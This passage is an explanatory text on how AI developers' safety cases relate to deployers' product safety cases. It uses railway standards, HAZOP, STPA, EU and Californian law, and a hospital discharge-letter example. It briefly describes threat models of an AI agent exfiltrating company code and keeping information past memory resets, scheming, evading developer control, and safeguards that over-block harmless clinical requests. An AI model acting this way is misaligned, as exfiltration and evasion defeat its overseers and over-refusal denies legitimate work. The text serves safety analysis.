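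Engineers who follow the standard can write a safety case for a generic product, a generic application or a specific application. For example, the manufacturer of an axle counter, which counts passing wheels to work out whether a stretch of track is clear, writes the generic product case. A signalling company then writes a generic application case for level crossings that lower their barriers when axle counters detect a train. The railway still needs a specific application case for each crossing, with its own road traffic, train speeds and maintenance staff.

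Conditions of use pass down this chain. The manufacturer might state that the counter is reliable only below a certain train speed, and only if someone tests it every year. The signalling company can deal with the speed limit in its design, but it has to pass the requirement for yearly testing on to the railway, whose staff will be at the crossing. The draft of CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the European text behind the British one, had a separate clause on managing these "safety-related application conditions".

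The generic cases save a lot of repeated work. BSI says the standard is meant to help railways in different countries accept each other's approvals of generic products and applications, but not of specific applications. The CRR, Ireland's rail regulator, accepts generic cases in support of a project, but only the project's own application-specific case can support an authorisation.

Under these rules, a developer's threat-scoped case would be at most part of a generic product case, and no hospital could start using a tool based on that case alone. A clinical software company could write the middle case for tools that draft clinical letters, which would spare hundreds of hospitals from repeating most of the analysis. Each hospital would still have to show that its own wards met the conditions.

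### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues call the frontier developers' approach "upstream" safety and the assessment of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. Upstream, developers test what a model can do, improve the model and add safeguards such as input filters. Downstream, engineers look for hazards in a particular application and trace their causes. They control the risk mainly by designing the whole system with backups, varied components and very reliable critical parts.

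The two groups also work with very different failure rates. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while jailbreaks in upstream tests can succeed tens of percent of the time. Whether a model is acceptable depends on where people use it, so McDermid and colleagues don't conclude that the models are unacceptable.

One proposal for making developers' findings useful to deployers is that developers describe the general ways in which models go wrong, called deviation classes. One example is distributional shift, where a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. A car engineer could turn this into specific questions about a vehicle trained in France and sold in Germany, such as whether the road signs are different, whether signs that look the same mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can read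 them from the same distance.

The term comes from hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a system's functions with a list of guide words and asks what each deviation would cause. The table below is an original illustration that applies four of the guide words to the hospital's discharge letters.

| Guide word | Deviation in the draft letter | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
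| Omission | It doesn't mention that the ward stopped a drug | The patient keeps taking the drug |
| Commission | It lists a drug that nobody prescribed | The patient takes a drug for no reason |
| Too much | It turns a daily dose into a twice-daily one | The patient takes an overdose |
| Other than | It gives the name of a similar-sounding drug | The patient takes the wrong drug |

A hospital can fill in this table without the developer's help, but it can't easily tell which rows are likely. If the developer told the hospital that its model sometimes drops items from long lists and sometimes treats an old note as current, the hospital could concentrate its tests on patients who take 15 drugs or have long records.

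McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and haven't tested it. Engineers can usually say what a conventional system is deviating from because it has a narrow purpose, but this is much less clear for a general-purpose model. McDermid and colleagues also think the analysis would be too slow to do by hand and would need software tools, possibly including AI.

Some upstream dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, don't fit this scheme. McDermid and colleagues call this theft a "particular risk", an aviation term for a single event with far-reaching effects. Their example is an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

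Another downstream idea, common mode failure, applies to the hospital. If the hospital added a second AI program to check the letters, and both programs used the same model, the checker could miss exactly the mistakes the first one made. Different models trained on the same data might also share weaknesses. The hospital would have to ask its suppliers which models they use.

### The BIG argument

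Habli and colleagues propose a structure for joining the pieces. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the argument has four kinds of module:

- The ethics argument covers the system's benefits, its harms, its effects on people's autonomy, and whether these fall fairly on everyone affected.
- The system safety argument covers the product in its setting, including the people who use and oversee it. It follows the SACE guidance.
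- The purpose-specific model argument shows that a model trained or adapted for one job meets the safety requirements that the system argument sets for it.
- The general-purpose model argument covers dangerous capabilities. For each one, the developer argues that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough.

The ethics argument rests on one or more system arguments, each of which rests on one or more model arguments. A threat-scoped case fits in the general-purpose module. If the hospital gave the model a tool for searching drug guidance, the hospital could justify that tool in the purpose-specific module.

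Habli and colleagues illustrate the modules with separate examples, the most complete of which is the AI system for treating sepsis. Researchers found that the system recommended a sudden large change in vasopressor dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Such changes can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. The researchers traced this hazard back to a training requirement, added a penalty for sudden large dose changes and retrained the model, which reduced the figure to 8%.

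The hospital with the discharge letters couldn't do the same, because it can't change how a frontier developer trains its model. The example for the general-purpose module is a set of tests that the UK and US AI safety institutes ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, with no particular product in mind. So the examples cover both ends of the structure but don't include an argument that connects a frontier model's test results to the safety of a product. Habli and colleagues say case studies on actual systems are urgently needed. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) build on the BIG argument for engineers who put closed-source general-purpose models into safety-critical systems. They warn that these models can be more complex than established, context-specific methods were designed to handle.

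Another of the BIG examples illustrates how practice in an operating context can differ from written procedure. Under a hospital's procedure, nurses in intensive care should always have a written prescription before they give a drug through a drip. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to go ahead and write the prescription later. An AI system that insisted on seeing the prescription first could delay urgent treatment. Likewise, a hospital might have a rule that doctors check each discharge letter separately, while in practice they sign 20 at once before going home. A safety case based on the rule would wrongly assume that each letter gets its own check.

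### Hazard analysis by STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and other industries. It has four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in bad enough conditions.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback they get.
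3. For each control action, ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to do it at all, to do it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to do it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published sketch of a company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent might try to smuggle out the company's code. To keep the demonstration short, Mylius followed only one of six losses, one of 18 hazards and four unsafe control actions. In one of the four, staff wait too long to shut the agent down after it tries to send out code. In another, the agent stores information in the company's files and can still use it after the software resets the agent's memory. Testers who examined only the language model would have no reason to look for this, because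 it involves both the memory reset and the file store.

Mylius argues that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis might miss. The demonstration makes this plausible, but it used a hypothetical company and assumed that an earlier threat model had already supplied the hazards. It is therefore better evidence that STPA can explain how a known hazard arises than that it can find hazards nobody has thought of. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google, which concerned the reliability of online services rather than AI. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

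The hospital's system is small enough for a full analysis. The doctor's signature is one control action. A doctor might sign without reading the letter, or sign before the last blood test comes back and changes the dose. If nobody signs, the patient goes home without a letter. Of these three failures, only signing without reading depends much on how good the model's draft is.

### A customer tries to use a developer's case

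Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tested the division of work from the customer's side. They imagined RobotCorp, a company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its robots' software. A team of four, with a research leader and the developer of the method, spent 12 weeks playing the company's safety experts and decision-makers. They tried to use DeepMind's published argument about scheming as the supplier's half of RobotCorp's safety case, but it didn't work, for three reasons:

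- DeepMind's claim was about use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight. A customer gets the model but not the people and systems that watch it.
- The claim ruled out only severe harm, which outside reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.
- DeepMind and the reviewers had raised objections to the argument that nobody had resolved.

The team then wrote RobotCorp's own argument. They first narrowed the decision from general use across the company to a coding agent for its product developers. They also described the "system-in-context": what the company is assuring, what it relies on without assuring, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim holds.

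RobotCorp assured its own configured copy of the model, with the software and permissions around it. It also assured the monitoring of the agent's code, and changes to the robots that would limit the damage if harmful code got through. It relied on Gemini as supplied, the internet and its other departments without assuring them. The claim lasted three months. If the company moved to a new version of the model, the agent would lose permission to add code to products until staff had revalidated the system.

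This description is much more precise than "internal deployment", but it didn't make the agent safe. The team had no evidence that the new controls would work and hadn't resolved the objection that an AI agent might act faster than its overseers. The team changed the decision again, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. That result could be valuable to a real company, which would learn what was missing before the agent touched a product.

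The trial shows that a customer can write such a description and that doing so can change the decision. It doesn't show that the resulting product would be safer, because the company was fictional and the people who ran the trial had also developed the method.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply component safety cases with three kinds of information:

- the conditions under which the developer's claim holds, and what the customer has to do to keep it true
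- the known ways in which the model can fail or come under attack, with data on reliability
- capability test results for an identified version and configuration, so that customers can judge how strong their own controls need to be

They think an inability argument that makes no assumptions about oversight would be a very useful component case, but they doubt that developers will be able to make one for the most capable models. An argument that a model is aligned, and so can't cause harm no matter where people use it, would meet the same need, but they know of no such case. If they are right, customers will increasingly have to depend on safeguards and will need to know exactly which ones.

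Ziosi and colleagues found no standard method for recording what a frontier AI product depends on, or who is responsible where one company's part meets another's. Some researchers have proposed "AI bills of materials", modelled on a manufacturer's parts list. Fine-tuning makes responsibility harder to assign, because a customer that retrains a model becomes partly its producer.

### How the law divides the duties

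The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems with particular uses. The provider of a model with systemic risk, which broadly means one of the most capable models, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

Other duties apply to high-risk systems, such as some medical devices and systems that rank job applicants. The provider must manage the risks of the system's intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor how it works and assign oversight to competent people. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*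 (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

So European law contains something like both scopes. The model provider assesses a few grave risks across all uses, while the provider of a high-risk system assesses many risks in one use. But neither assessment covers the ordinary hazards of a product outside the high-risk categories.

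If the hospital were in the EU, its position would depend largely on medical device law. A tool that only rearranges a patient's record might not count as a medical device, while one that recommends doses probably would. The hospital could be a provider under the Act as well as a user, because it built the tool itself. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limits. This includes intended tasks and input formats, but it doesn't have to include an error rate for drug lists.

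The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, including risks to public health.

The code does cover context. Signatories should take account of the software that a model will foreseeably become part of, and test the model with tools like those they expect people to use. They also have to report how people have used the model and are expected to use it. But they do all this to assess systemic risks, so a developer might study hospital software as a route to a large cyberattack without asking how often the software gets a dose wrong.

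California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers and is much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
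- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

If a faulty model gave 60 patients fatal doses in a single incident, the death toll would be high enough, but an accidental error probably wouldn't fit any of the three descriptions.

McDermid and colleagues also suggest a way to divide the work of regulators. Regulators for shipping, medicine and other sectors would keep responsibility for AI products in their fields. National AI regulators would advise them and deal with direct uses of general-purpose models and risks that cut across sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at the same time. The proposal would depend on sector regulators telling the AI regulators about problems that could spread.

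### The hospital's safety case

If the developer has published a sound safeguard argument about biological weapons for version 1 of its model, the hospital can use it for one row of its own safety case but has to write most of the rest itself, as the table below shows.

| Hazard | What the developer's case gives the hospital | What the hospital has to argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with a biological weapon | An argument that the risk is acceptable while the safeguards are running | The tool uses the model through a service that has those safeguards, and only ward doctors can open it |
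| A wrong dose that a patient takes | Nothing | Wrong doses are rare enough in drafts, and doctors catch enough of them |
| Health details that reach the wrong person | Little, unless the case also covers the security of customers' data | The tool opens the right record, and staff send the letter to the right people |
| A letter that the model refuses to write | Perhaps a figure for how often the safeguards block harmless requests | Staff notice the refusal and write the letter themselves |

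The last row exists partly because of the developer's safeguards. A patient who came in after swallowing pesticide needs an accurate letter about the poison, but a filter meant to stop poisoners might block it.

The argument about wrong doses needs the most evidence. The following figures are invented. The hospital sends 20,000 letters a year with an average of five drugs each, or 100,000 doses. Version 1 gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, so its drafts contain 100 wrong doses a year. In the trial with 200 planted errors, doctors catch 190, or 95%. At that rate, they miss five of the 100 wrong doses each year.

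Even if the trial were perfectly realistic, 200 errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share that doctors miss runs from about 2.4% to 9%, or two to nine missed wrong doses a year. If doctors on real night shifts miss 20%, they would miss 20 a year. The hospital also has to consider which drugs are involved, because a wrong dose of a blood thinner is much more dangerous than a wrong dose of a vitamin. It might decide that a pharmacist should check every blood thinner. To tell whether the tool has made patients safer, it also needs to know how many wrong doses doctors send out when they write the letters themselves.

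The hospital can collect most of this evidence by running the tool on old records and watching how doctors work. Some things it can learn only from the developer:

- **Known failures.** The developer may have seen the model drop items from long lists in thousands of other products. The hospital may not see it until a patient is hurt.
- **Conditions of use.** OpenAI, for example, monitors GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised actions in some of its programming interfaces but not in an older one. A hospital that built its tool on the older one would need to know whether the developer's argument still applied.
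- **Changes.** The hospital needs notice of new filters and settings as well as new models. In the example safeguard case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. The version number could stay the same while the tool starts to refuse letters that it wrote the day before.

One hospital probably can't make a large AI company provide all this, but a national health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals might be able to require it in the contract.

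Suppose the developer releases version 2, which reduces the number of wrong doses in the drafts from 100 a year to 50. But the remaining errors look more plausible, and doctors who have come to trust the tool read less carefully, so they catch only 80%. Ten wrong doses a year now get past them, twice as many as before. The letters are more dangerous even though the developer could truthfully report that the model had improved.

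The hospital therefore has to test both the new model and the doctors who check its work. It could start by having pharmacists compare 2,000 of version 2's drafts, or about 10,000 doses, with the patients' records. If they found five errors, the expected number, the hospital could be 95% confident only that the true error rate was below about one in 950 doses, which wouldn't be enough to show that version 2 was better than version 1. The hospital would then have to repeat the trial with planted errors, using the more plausible kind of mistake that version 2 makes.

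Until the hospital has finished, it should keep using version 1, much as RobotCorp's agent would lose its right to add code after an update. The developer has to keep version 1 available long enough for this, but may not be able to. If someone finds a way to use version 1 for a serious cyberattack, the developer may have to withdraw it within a day, and the developer's own safety case may depend on a promise to do so. The hospital's case therefore has to include a plan for a sudden withdrawal, which could leave doctors who haven't written a discharge letter in a year with 50 patients waiting to go home.
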